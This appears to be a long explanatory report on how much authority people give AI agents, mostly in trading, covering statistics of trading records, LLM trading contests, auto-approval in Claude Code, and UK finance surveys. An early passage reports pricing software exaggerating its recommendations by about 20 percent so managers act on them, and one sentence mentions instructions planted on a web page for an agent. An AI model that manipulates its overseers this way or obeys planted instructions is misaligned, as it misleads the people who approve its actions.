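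Garcia and colleagues modelled the managers' behaviour to estimate how much the hotels lost through wrong prices. Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced the loss by only 1 to 2 percent. Letting the software set every price would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. About 80 percent of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often. Requiring approval therefore lost the hotels money mainly because prices stayed out of date, and a firm that counts only its managers' time in *c* will set its threshold too low.

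Waiting for approval may even have made the recommendations worse. The software's designer benefits when a hotel's revenue rises, and a manager is more likely to act on a large proposed change than a small one. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software therefore exaggerated its recommended changes by about 20 percent, proposing an increase of 12 euros when its information justified 10. A manager who followed that recommendation would set the price too high. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, since no hotel actually handed over its prices for the study, but they suggest that requiring approval can change what the software recommends as well as which recommendations take effect.

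Some pricing companies already offer a compromise, in which the software changes prices by itself within a set range and a manager has to approve anything outside it. This would let a hotel make small changes promptly while its managers concentrate on large ones. But the managers in the study copied the software's recommendation even more often after large changes to it, doing so in 95 percent of the price changes they made when the recommendation had changed by more than 10 percent of the current price.

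## What a trading record can and cannot prove

The owner of the small firm could double her approval threshold if she believed that her agent made mistakes in 0.5 percent of its orders rather than 1 percent. She would probably base that belief on its record so far. A good record is the usual reason for giving an agent more authority, but it can take hundreds of trades to show that errors are rare, and many years to show that profits come from skill.

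### How many clean trades are enough

Suppose an agent has made *n* trades without an error, and each trade has the same chance *p* of an error, whatever happened in the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 1,000 error-free trades, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 percent. At that rate, the next 50,000 trades would contain about 150 errors. The agent's true error rate may be much lower, but 1,000 trades are too few to show it.

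The owner would need 600 clean orders to support her figure of 0.5 percent, and more if she misses some mistakes. Her careful checks catch only 80 percent of mistakes, so the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n) and she needs 750 clean orders. At 5 dollars a check, checking them costs 3,750 dollars. If she only glances at each order and catches 20 percent of the mistakes, she needs 3,000 clean orders.

The rule treats trades as independent, but a faulty price feed can spoil a whole day's orders. If the 1,000 trades took place over 20 days, the owner has only 20 clean days as evidence against that fault, and the upper bound on how often it occurs is about 14 percent of days. A feed that fails on one day in 100 would still have an 82 percent chance of running for 20 days without a failure. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they analysed two large groups of AI trading agents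 in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their trade-by-trade uncertainty ranges were about 2.5 times too narrow, so they now count days instead.

The rule of three also ignores the size of an error. In one of those groups, the exchange or its simulation forcibly closed 3.2 percent of positions because losses had used up the money backing them. Those positions accounted for 74 percent of the money lost on losing trades. At the average rate of forced closure, a user who judged an agent by its first 30 positions would have had about a 38 percent chance of seeing none.

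### How long skill takes to show

It takes longer to judge profits, because prices move a great deal for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. The *Sharpe ratio* compares an agent's return with the size of those movements:

*S* = (*R* − *r*)/*σ*,

where *R* is the average annual return, *r* is the return on cash and *σ* is the standard deviation of annual returns. Over *T* years, luck gives the average return a standard error of *σ*/√*T*. Dividing *R* − *r* by that standard error gives the t-statistic:

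*t* = *S*√*T*.

By convention, a *t* of 2 counts as significant, because luck alone would produce a value at least that far from zero only about 5 percent of the time. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of trading to reach that threshold, and an agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. Suppose an agent beats cash by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, which gives it a ratio of 0.5. After a single year in which it beat cash by 8 points, its true average could plausibly be anything from 24 points below cash to 40 points above it.

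For a Sharpe ratio based on one year of data, the formula gives a 95 percent range about 3.9 wide. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the ranges for 26 runs of AI trading agents and found a median width of 3.9.

An agent that passes this test has only beaten cash, which an index fund usually does too if held long enough. A stricter test measures *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to common styles, such as buying recent winners. In Wang's runs of about a year, alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so only an alpha of around 14 points would have been statistically significant. At that level of noise, a true alpha of 3 points a year, which would be excellent, would take about 23 years to become significant.

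### Records that look better than they are

Even a very high t-statistic can be worthless if the strategy risks a rare large loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a strategy beats cash by an average of 1 percent in ordinary months, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, but loses 60 percent in one month out of 50. It loses 0.22 percent a month on average. Yet it has a 48 percent chance of going three years without a 60 percent loss, and its record would then show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 and a t-statistic of about 6.

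Both tests also depend on conditions staying the same. An agent that buys after every fall will have a good record if prices have always recovered. Similarly, 1,000 clean trades in a calm market are poor evidence of how an agent would handle missing prices in a crash.

The agent may also change. If 800 of its 1,000 clean trades came before a model update, the new version has only 200, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends starting a new record after each update. A four-year test of skill would then be almost impossible to finish, because models change so often. A contest in October 2025 used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Wang's study a year later tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. An old record can also make an agent look worse than it now is, as it did for Anthropic's office shop, which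 became profitable after it got new models and tools.

Choosing the best of many agents can also make luck look like skill. Among 1,000 agents with no skill, about 23 would be expected to show a *t* above 2 by luck, and those are the ones people hear about. Checking one agent repeatedly has a similar effect. As data came in, Barton and colleagues saw the p-value of one of their comparisons (the probability of a result at least that strong by luck) go from 0.0067 to 0.19, then down to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first or last figure would have reported a statistically significant result.

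### Trials of language models as traders

Wang's study, from November 2026, is the newest of the trials and accounts for luck most carefully. It simulated 91 runs of six small and mid-size models over three periods. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large American companies. The agents made decisions every fifth trading day and paid at least 0.05 percent on each trade. The returns below come from the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates from the models.

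| Period | Fund tracking the S&P 500 | Average return, worst to best model | Simple trend-following rule | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022, a falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020, a crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

The agents' cash holdings explain much of this pattern, since an investor who is half in cash loses less when the market falls and earns less when it rises. The agents also moved in and out of stocks at bad times. In 2020 they had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14 percent at the March low and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

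No run had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 percentage points a year. Wang also compared each trade with random stocks from the same industry on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index fund in 2020, but in a single run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5.2 percentage points apart, so one run proves little.

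Barton and colleagues replayed 416 market situations with three leading models and detected no difference in the quality of the models' decisions, though larger models might still do better. Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run, while a Qwen model cost $8.

Barton and colleagues' records cover 3,505 accounts on DX Terminal Pro, which users funded with real cryptocurrency. Each account had an agent running the same Qwen model, and the agents traded 12 memecoins (tokens that people buy mostly to speculate) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. But every swap cost 2.3 percent, and buying and selling with the whole account 15 times would halve it even if prices never moved, so the losses show little about the model's judgement.

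Fees explain less of the losses on the group's second platform, where several hundred agents traded crypto futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money. By late July the agents had lost 217,000 dollars, and would have lost 148,000 without fees. In one week in August, 15 percent of them were in profit, compared with 53 percent of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The simulation also left out some costs of real trading. These unflattering results are easier to believe because Barton and colleagues work for the laboratory that built both platforms.

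The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, in which the American startup Nof1 gives language models real money and lets them trade without human help. The latest completed season, 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests, $320,000 in total, and traded tokens that track American technology shares. The rules varied by contest. One required strict limits on losses, and another showed the models how their rivals were doing.

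Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). A fund holding the same large companies would lose that much in two weeks only in a severe crash. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 12 percent across its four contests, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions.

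In the first season, six models started with 10,000 dollars each and traded crypto futures for 17 days from 18 October 2025. They could borrow to hold positions of up to 20 times their own money, and at that limit a 5 percent price move against them can wipe out the stake. Qwen3-Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5 percent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 percent, and the six together lost 28 percent. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different closing balances for the four losers but names the same two winners.

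Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini paid $1,331. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43, so the number of trades is a poor guide to fees when positions differ in size. Fees made up less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, and most of the rest came from its positions.

Sina points out that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, so it is unclear whether Qwen did better than someone who held bitcoin. Even with a benchmark, a trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a *t* of 2 in 17 days. Nof1 itself warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck. It plans a longer second season, which had not begun by 27 November 2026.

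Other contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Backtests, which run a strategy on past prices, can cover much longer periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER to test two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. FinMem's developers had reported that it gained 62 percent trading Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023. Li and colleagues repeated that test with ordinary commissions, and FinMem gained 20 percent with one model and 5 percent with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla shares, which fell 20 percent.

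The advantage mostly disappeared in a wider test. Over the long period, with randomly selected companies, including some that had since left the market, buying and holding earned 6.7 percent a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5 percent and FinMem lost 0.1 percent. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0 percent a year against 9.9 percent for buying and holding, but with a much lower Sharpe ratio. Earlier studies had often tested only a few famous companies, such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because their shares did well.

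### When the model has already read the answer

Backtests of language models also suffer from *leakage*, in which the agent making a decision has information from after the date of that decision. If a model's training data includes text from 2025, it also covers the crash of 2020, so a test on 2020 prices may measure the model's memory. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its answers were much less accurate for periods after its training data ended.

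Hiding names and dates helps limit a model's use of memory, but Zhu and Cai cite evidence that models can still recognise the data. In Wang's trading runs, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real names did not improve its forecasts, so memory made little difference. The training data for the models in FINSABER also covered most of the years they traded, but the models still did poorly. Memory is therefore a bigger worry when a backtest shows success.

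Leakage can also come from the test itself. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent a trade. But many of the headlines had come out in the evening, after the closing price at which the rule supposedly traded. When the test used the correct times and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07 percent.

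Test scores also depend on how the test days are chosen. The firm Everesteer found that in 26 of 28 runs, AI agents scored noticeably higher on randomly chosen days than in a private test, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*. Random test days fall between days the developer has already used, so the agent may have learned from what happened just before and after them.

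Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing a model only on events after its training data ends, or by training models on text that stops at a chosen date. Live trading avoids the problem altogether, but nobody can repeat it, so a new model can never trade live on the same days as earlier models.

### Evidence of success

The most credible successes come from narrower tasks than running a whole portfolio. Zhu and Cai's review, which covers research up to 31 August 2026, describes a study that used only headlines published after the model's training data ended. The model's assessments of these headlines helped predict later price movements, especially after bad news and for smaller companies. Their predictive power weakened as more people used such models. Wang found almost no value in headlines, but tested only large companies, whose prices adjust quickly.

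Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models, reported that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. A correct forecast does not guarantee a profitable trade, because the price may already reflect it.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated brokerage account gained 34.5 percent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. The account's largest fall from a peak was also bigger than the fund's. Because the account ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the language models, the result is evidence about those rules over less than six months and has little bearing on language models.

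Zhu and Cai also report that hedge funds using AI outperformed others at first, but their lead shrank over time. In another study, researchers recorded language models' daily share recommendations before the results were known, and portfolios based on them earned no significant abnormal return. The review concludes that public evidence does not show that any general kind of AI system keeps beating the market after accounting for costs and risk. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open what private firms have achieved, since a firm that publishes a profitable strategy invites others to copy it.

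Agents have done better at following instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. It then held less in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest fall from a peak was 9 points smaller. A principal can see within weeks whether an agent follows an instruction like this, but needs years to judge its skill. Still, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent, so a cash rule that matters should be a hard limit.

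## How agents come to act alone more often

A principal can widen an agent's mandate on purpose, by raising a threshold after enough good results. Mandates also widen for reasons that have little to do with the agent's record. A user may tire of confirming orders, a supplier may add a tool or change a default setting, or a competitor may start to act faster than any person can. Several of these often happen together, so it can be hard to work out later why an agent has the authority it has.

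### How a mandate widens

The investor with the 10,000-dollar account might raise her approval threshold from 500 to 1,000 dollars after three months without a mistake. If her agent placed 60 orders in that time, its error rate could still be up to 5 percent by the rule of three. After the change, she no longer checks orders between 500 and 1,000 dollars, so she learns less about how the agent performs. She would have less evidence for her next increase than for this one, unless she keeps checking a random sample of the orders that no longer need her approval.

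Users can also give up approvals gradually. Many programs put a "don't ask again" button beside the request for permission, and users click it for actions that seem harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. An investor could make the same mistake by exempting "exchange-traded funds" from approval with only index funds in mind, since the category also includes funds that borrow to triple each day's gains and losses.

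Letting an agent trade new instruments widens its mandate even when every number in the mandate stays the same, as when Robinhood added options and crypto to the shares that agents could trade. With 500 dollars, an agent can buy ten shares at 50 dollars each, and a 10 percent fall costs the investor 50 dollars. The same 500 dollars might buy options to purchase 500 of those shares, at 1 dollar a share. If the share price has not risen by the time the options expire, the investor loses the full 500 dollars. The amount an agent can spend without approval therefore needs to be much lower for options than for shares.

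Agents can come to act alone more often because a company changes a default setting, which applies to every user who doesn't choose another. Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action by default, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

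Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97 percent of requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the checking program blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may do better on their own projects. Willison accepts that the automatic check is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still misses 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

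A supplier can widen many agents' mandates in one day without any of their principals deciding to. It can also narrow them, as Robinhood did when it turned trade approvals on by default for its own agents.

Competition may force a principal to let her agent act alone even when the agent is no better than before. Suppose a dealer's agent finds 1,000 shares on offer at 10 cents below their value, a gain of 100 dollars if it buys them. The dealer takes 30 seconds to approve a purchase. While people do most of the buying, such offers last five minutes on average, and she gets about 90 percent of them, assuming that an offer is equally likely to disappear in any second. Then her rivals let their agents buy without asking, and the average offer lasts five seconds. If she still approves each purchase, she now gets about one offer in 400, while an agent that acted alone within a second would get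 82 percent. The average cost of requiring her approval has risen from about 9 dollars an offer to about 82.

This pressure is strong in fast trading but weak elsewhere. A pension fund, for example, gains nothing by changing its allocation within a second. Firms may also hurry out of a general fear of falling behind. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that the new risks come primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace".

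### Starting small

Economists have a theory of why a relationship should begin with little at stake. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is honest. The partners choose together how much to put at stake, and either can betray the other at any time. In a related model, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient outcomes generally have the partners start small and raise the stakes as the relationship continues, so an early betrayal does little harm. Two honest partners can reach cooperation this way however pessimistic they are at the start.

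*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports an experiment on this choice. In each round, a sender decides how far to trust a receiver, who then either returns the trust or defaults. The basic version has these payoffs, in points.

| Sender's choice | If the receiver returns the trust | If the receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Sender 32, receiver 22 | Sender 20, receiver 42 |
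| Medium trust | Sender 44, receiver 36 | Sender 12, receiver 72 |
| High trust | Sender 56, receiver 42 | Sender 0, receiver 80 |

A sender who does not trust at all gets 24 points, and the receiver gets 15.

Suppose a sender and a receiver meet for ten rounds. An untrustworthy receiver defaults at the first chance, and the sender never trusts him again. A sender who shows no trust in any round gets 240 points. If one receiver in five is trustworthy, a sender who starts with high trust averages 285 points, while one who tries low trust for a round before moving to high trust averages 296. If three in five are trustworthy, starting with high trust is better, averaging 422 points against 416. Compared with starting at high trust, testing with low trust first gets the sender 24 fewer points with a trustworthy receiver and 20 more with an untrustworthy one, so testing is better when fewer than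 about 45 percent of receivers are trustworthy.

A calculating receiver would wait longer to default. He could repay low trust for 22 points and then default on high trust for 80, which beats defaulting at once for 42 and getting 15 in the next round. The sender therefore learns little about him from one low-stakes test, and she does better to raise her trust in several steps.

Ordinary software faults don't depend on how much money is at stake, so a small trial can reveal more about a program than about a swindler, who may behave honestly until there is enough to steal. But a small trial can still miss some dangers. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent on a web page can wait until the account is worth robbing. An agent that trades well with 500 dollars may also do badly with 500,000, because orders of that size move the price against it.

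Caution can also reduce earnings. Kartal and colleagues compared four versions of their game with all-or-nothing versions, in which the sender could choose only high trust or none. Gradual trust raised the two players' combined payoff in only one of the four. In that version, some receivers were computers programmed to always default, and senders earned relatively little from trusting. In the others, most senders were willing to trust fully from the start, and the option of starting small either made no difference or reduced the combined payoff. A firm that already has good reason to expect its software to work can similarly lose money by moving slowly, as the hotels did when prices were held up for managers.

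### Why authority can also shrink

In other models, an agent's freedom falls over time. In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018), a principal relies on an agent to judge a stream of projects, but the agent would like to adopt every project, good or bad. In each period, the principal either lets the agent decide or freezes adoption, according to a summary of the published version, *Repeated delegation* (2020).

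The principal rewards the agent for restraint today by letting him adopt some bad projects later. But she cannot commit to rewarding him forever, and under the best arrangements available to them, the agent inevitably loses autonomy. The organisation ends up with less revenue but a higher return on what it spends. For example, a firm might spend 1,000 dollars on projects that bring in 1,150 when it is young, and 400 dollars on projects that bring in 500 when it is older. Its return rises from 15 to 25 percent, while its revenue falls by more than half.

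*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014) reaches a similar result for an owner and an employee. The owner gains from delegation only if the employee picks the owner's preferred project, but the owner cannot see whether that project was available. Over time the firm goes from flexible to rigid, and its profits decline.

Software does not need a reward for restraint, so these mechanisms do not apply to it directly. They might apply to its supplier, who usually wants customers to use the agent for more things but may show restraint to keep a large client. The better reason to reduce the software's own authority is that conditions have changed since the principal granted it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, offer some support for the familiar approval threshold. They find that when a better-informed agent's aims differ only slightly from the principal's,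 it is best to let the agent decide freely up to a limit.

### Authority that moves below a ceiling

A proposal from November 2026 would make reductions as routine as increases. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates the most that an agent may ever do from what it may do now. The principal sets the first, the ceiling. The second, the agent's effective authority, depends on current evidence but always satisfies

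*A*(*t*) ⪯ *C*,

where *C* is the ceiling, *A*(*t*) is the effective authority at time *t*, and ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". However good the agent's results are, only the principal can raise *C*.

When something changes, the system looks for the evidence that depended on it and checks which claims about the agent still have support. It then applies the principal's policy to those claims to set the new level. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. Last month's test of a trading agent may have been sound, but if it covered only calm markets, it provides little evidence of how the agent will perform in today's turbulent market.

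The investor could use the scheme with a ceiling of 1,000 dollars for orders that need no approval.

| Situation | Effect on the evidence | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trading, tested version of the agent | All of it applies | Orders up to 1,000 dollars go through alone |
| Prices swing twice as much as usual | Tests in calm markets no longer apply | Orders up to 200 dollars go through alone |
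| Prices arrive late | Nothing supports the agent's price checks | Every order waits for approval |
| The supplier replaces the model | The record belongs to the old version | The agent only makes suggestions |

When prices arrive on time again, the agent regains its earlier authority without any action by the investor.

An order can also become out of date between approval and execution. Shajari numbers each state of authority, and the number goes up by one whenever the agent's authority expands or shrinks. Suppose the system approves an order under state 41, but while the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the trading limit because of new evidence, which starts state 42. A check just before the order reaches the broker rejects it, and the agent must ask again under the new limit.

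Shajari tested the design in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can follow such rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses. Somebody has to list the relevant conditions in advance and measure them reliably. A high ceiling also brings back the original problem, because the agent can rise to it without anyone making a further decision. The principal should therefore set the ceiling no higher than she would accept when she isn't watching. She also needs a plan for sudden cuts to the agent's authority, since an agent that may only make suggestions can't sell the shares it bought an hour earlier.

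### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

In Amazon's retail business, several of these routes combined over the years. Its vendor managers worked with brands such as Tide, estimating how much detergent each warehouse would need, negotiating a price and placing the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, reports that in 2012 senior leaders began to examine whether people needed to do this work, an effort employees called Project Yoda.

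Ralf Herbrich joined Amazon in November 2012 as director of machine learning. His team's first methods, taken from textbooks, worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on those that customers bought only occasionally. The team tried one formula after another, each time simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with Amazon's actual figures. This was a demanding test because it compared the software with people who had done the same job. However, testing many formulas on one year's data can still favour one that fits that year by luck.

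When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' ordering tools, but still only as advice. In 2015 the programme became "Hands off the Wheel", and Amazon now expected managers to let the system act.

At first, managers could easily override Amazon's ordering software. In an example from Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign, and a manager could increase the order to meet demand the software had not forecast. But senior leaders soon set high targets for the share of actions that should involve no person, and they increasingly discouraged overrides. People had once approved the software's proposals, but managers now had to justify each override and in some cases get a more senior manager's approval.

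In about 2016 the software also took over negotiations for "lightning deals", which are brief sales on popular products. Suppliers entered their offers in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy. Eventually software assisted with or fully handled forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning across the retail business.

Competition inside Amazon added to the pressure. Outside sellers on its marketplace set their own prices and needed little help from its staff. In 2015 their sales overtook those of the retail team, which had far more employees. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the company's finances, reported that the marketplace had an operating margin of 10 percent, against 5 percent for retail.

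Former employees told both Kantrowitz and Bloomberg that the software did the job better, and one former vendor manager, Elaine Kwon, called it "a better model". Neither account compares costs or forecast errors. The fall in overrides is weak evidence that the software improved, because managers who must justify each override will make fewer of them either way. Amazon may also have lost some useful overrides. At Zalando, the better half of overrides raised profit, and a buyer who knows about a marketing campaign has the kind of information that a forecast lacks.

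The software also made mistakes that a buyer would not. It once forecast demand for white socks badly, and Herbrich ordered a review. TheWrap reports that Amazon's data contained 58,000 colour categories because of misspellings and unusual spellings. The forecasts recovered once the team standardised the colours.

Amazon's automated systems now place too many orders for people to approve each one. According to Mital's *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems*, they order hundreds of billions of dollars of stock a year across millions of products. Mital works on software that looks for abnormal orders. Amazon says it automated buying to free people to build new products rather than to eliminate jobs, and many vendor managers moved to other roles in the company.

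### What programmers let Claude Code do

The most detailed figures on how users give AI agents more authority come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default.

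Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This amounts to a move from human in the loop to human on the loop.

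Experience may not explain the whole increase in auto-approval. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results in February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may have needed time to adjust the default to suit them.

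The agent's longest turns also became longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. Because it rose steadily across model releases, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. The median turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

These habits could be dangerous in trading. A programmer who interrupts Claude can usually undo a bad edit, but an investor who interrupts an agent after an order has filled already owns the shares. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no more than a few percent were in finance. One small group of agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. Claude rated their autonomy 7.7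 out of 10, among the highest scores in the sample, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

### How far British financial firms have gone

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of AI with the FCA, provides better evidence on finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. Firms could give more than one answer.

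| How firms use agents | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| To support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| To act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| With conditional autonomy, where some actions need approval | 22% | 23 |
| With broad autonomy and little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Almost half of these firms let agents take some actions, but only about two firms gave them broad discretion. Even if the sample were random, so few cases would be consistent with a true share of firms granting broad discretion anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent. The firms also reported on their own practices, and those that chose to complete a long survey about AI may differ from the rest.

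No more than 9 percent of the firms surveyed, or about nine firms, expected to use agents to execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year. The same was true of starting payments and approving outcomes for customers. The respondents included banks and insurers as well as investment firms, and some may do little trading, so the trading figure probably understates interest among firms whose main business is trading.

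The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also reported a figure of 2 percent, but this was the share of AI uses, not of firms, that were fully autonomous. The matching numbers therefore don't show that nothing has changed. If 100 firms each had 20 uses, 2 percent would be 40 uses, which could belong to 40 different firms or to only two. The 2024 figure also covered every kind of AI. Nearly a third of the uses relied on gradient boosting, a statistical method that makes predictions from data but doesn't plan its own steps as an agent does.

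Other surveys give higher numbers. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 percent of those, or about 58 percent of all the firms, had given them autonomy. The difference from the British result may be mostly due to definitions, since an agent that follows predefined rules without asking could count as autonomous in one survey and not in another. In a global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarises, over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 percent had gone beyond a pilot.

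### Why large traders hold back

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Large banks have used execution algorithms for years, so the restriction presumably applies to the decision to trade rather than its execution.

Firms often don't understand the systems they buy, which is one reason for caution. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that British firms consider most important. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems deeply, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. In the same survey, DIGIT reports, 40 percent named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using outside suppliers' AI, and 34 percent named limited transparency.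 A faulty update from one supplier could also disrupt several firms at once.

Managers also have a personal reason to be careful. Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply its existing rules to agents, including the regime that holds senior managers responsible for wrongdoing. A manager who cannot explain why an agent bought something would struggle to defend the purchase.

The size of the trades may matter even more. Suppose reviewing a $10 million trade takes $50 of a trader's time and catches 80 percent of errors, and an error loses 5 percent of the trade's value. By the threshold formula, the review is worth its cost even if only one such trade in 5,000 contains an error. Large institutions already have traders who can do these reviews, and execution algorithms handle the work that is too fast for them. An AI agent would also choose the trades, and its skill at that could take many years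 to prove. An individual with a small account has much less to gain from checking each order, so it makes sense that consumer brokers have moved first.

### What consumers say they would hand over

Most consumers in Britain are not ready to delegate either. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, presents an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British adults with bank accounts. The survey described three kinds of financial AI and asked people whether they would use them if they were available now.

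| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
| Review accounts and make recommendations | 36% |
| Take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act alone on preset instructions or goals | 20% |

Willingness to let the AI act alone was higher, at 28 percent, among people who already used AI. Some expected to delegate more with time. A member of one of the FCA's focus groups said that once the technology was more familiar, "I can open it up to do more things for me".

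Although 20 percent of adults liked the idea of autonomous AI, far fewer may actually use it. Only 13 percent would give an AI tool real-time access to their financial information, which an agent would normally need to manage money alone. So at least a third of those who liked the idea were unwilling to give that access. And 24 percent of adults said that nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

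Among those open to persuasion, the most common requests were clear protection if something went wrong (32 percent) and evidence of accuracy (30 percent). Many people wrongly believe they already have such protection or don't know whether they do. In the survey, only 40 percent knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service turned out badly.

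## How supervision weakens and how authority is taken back

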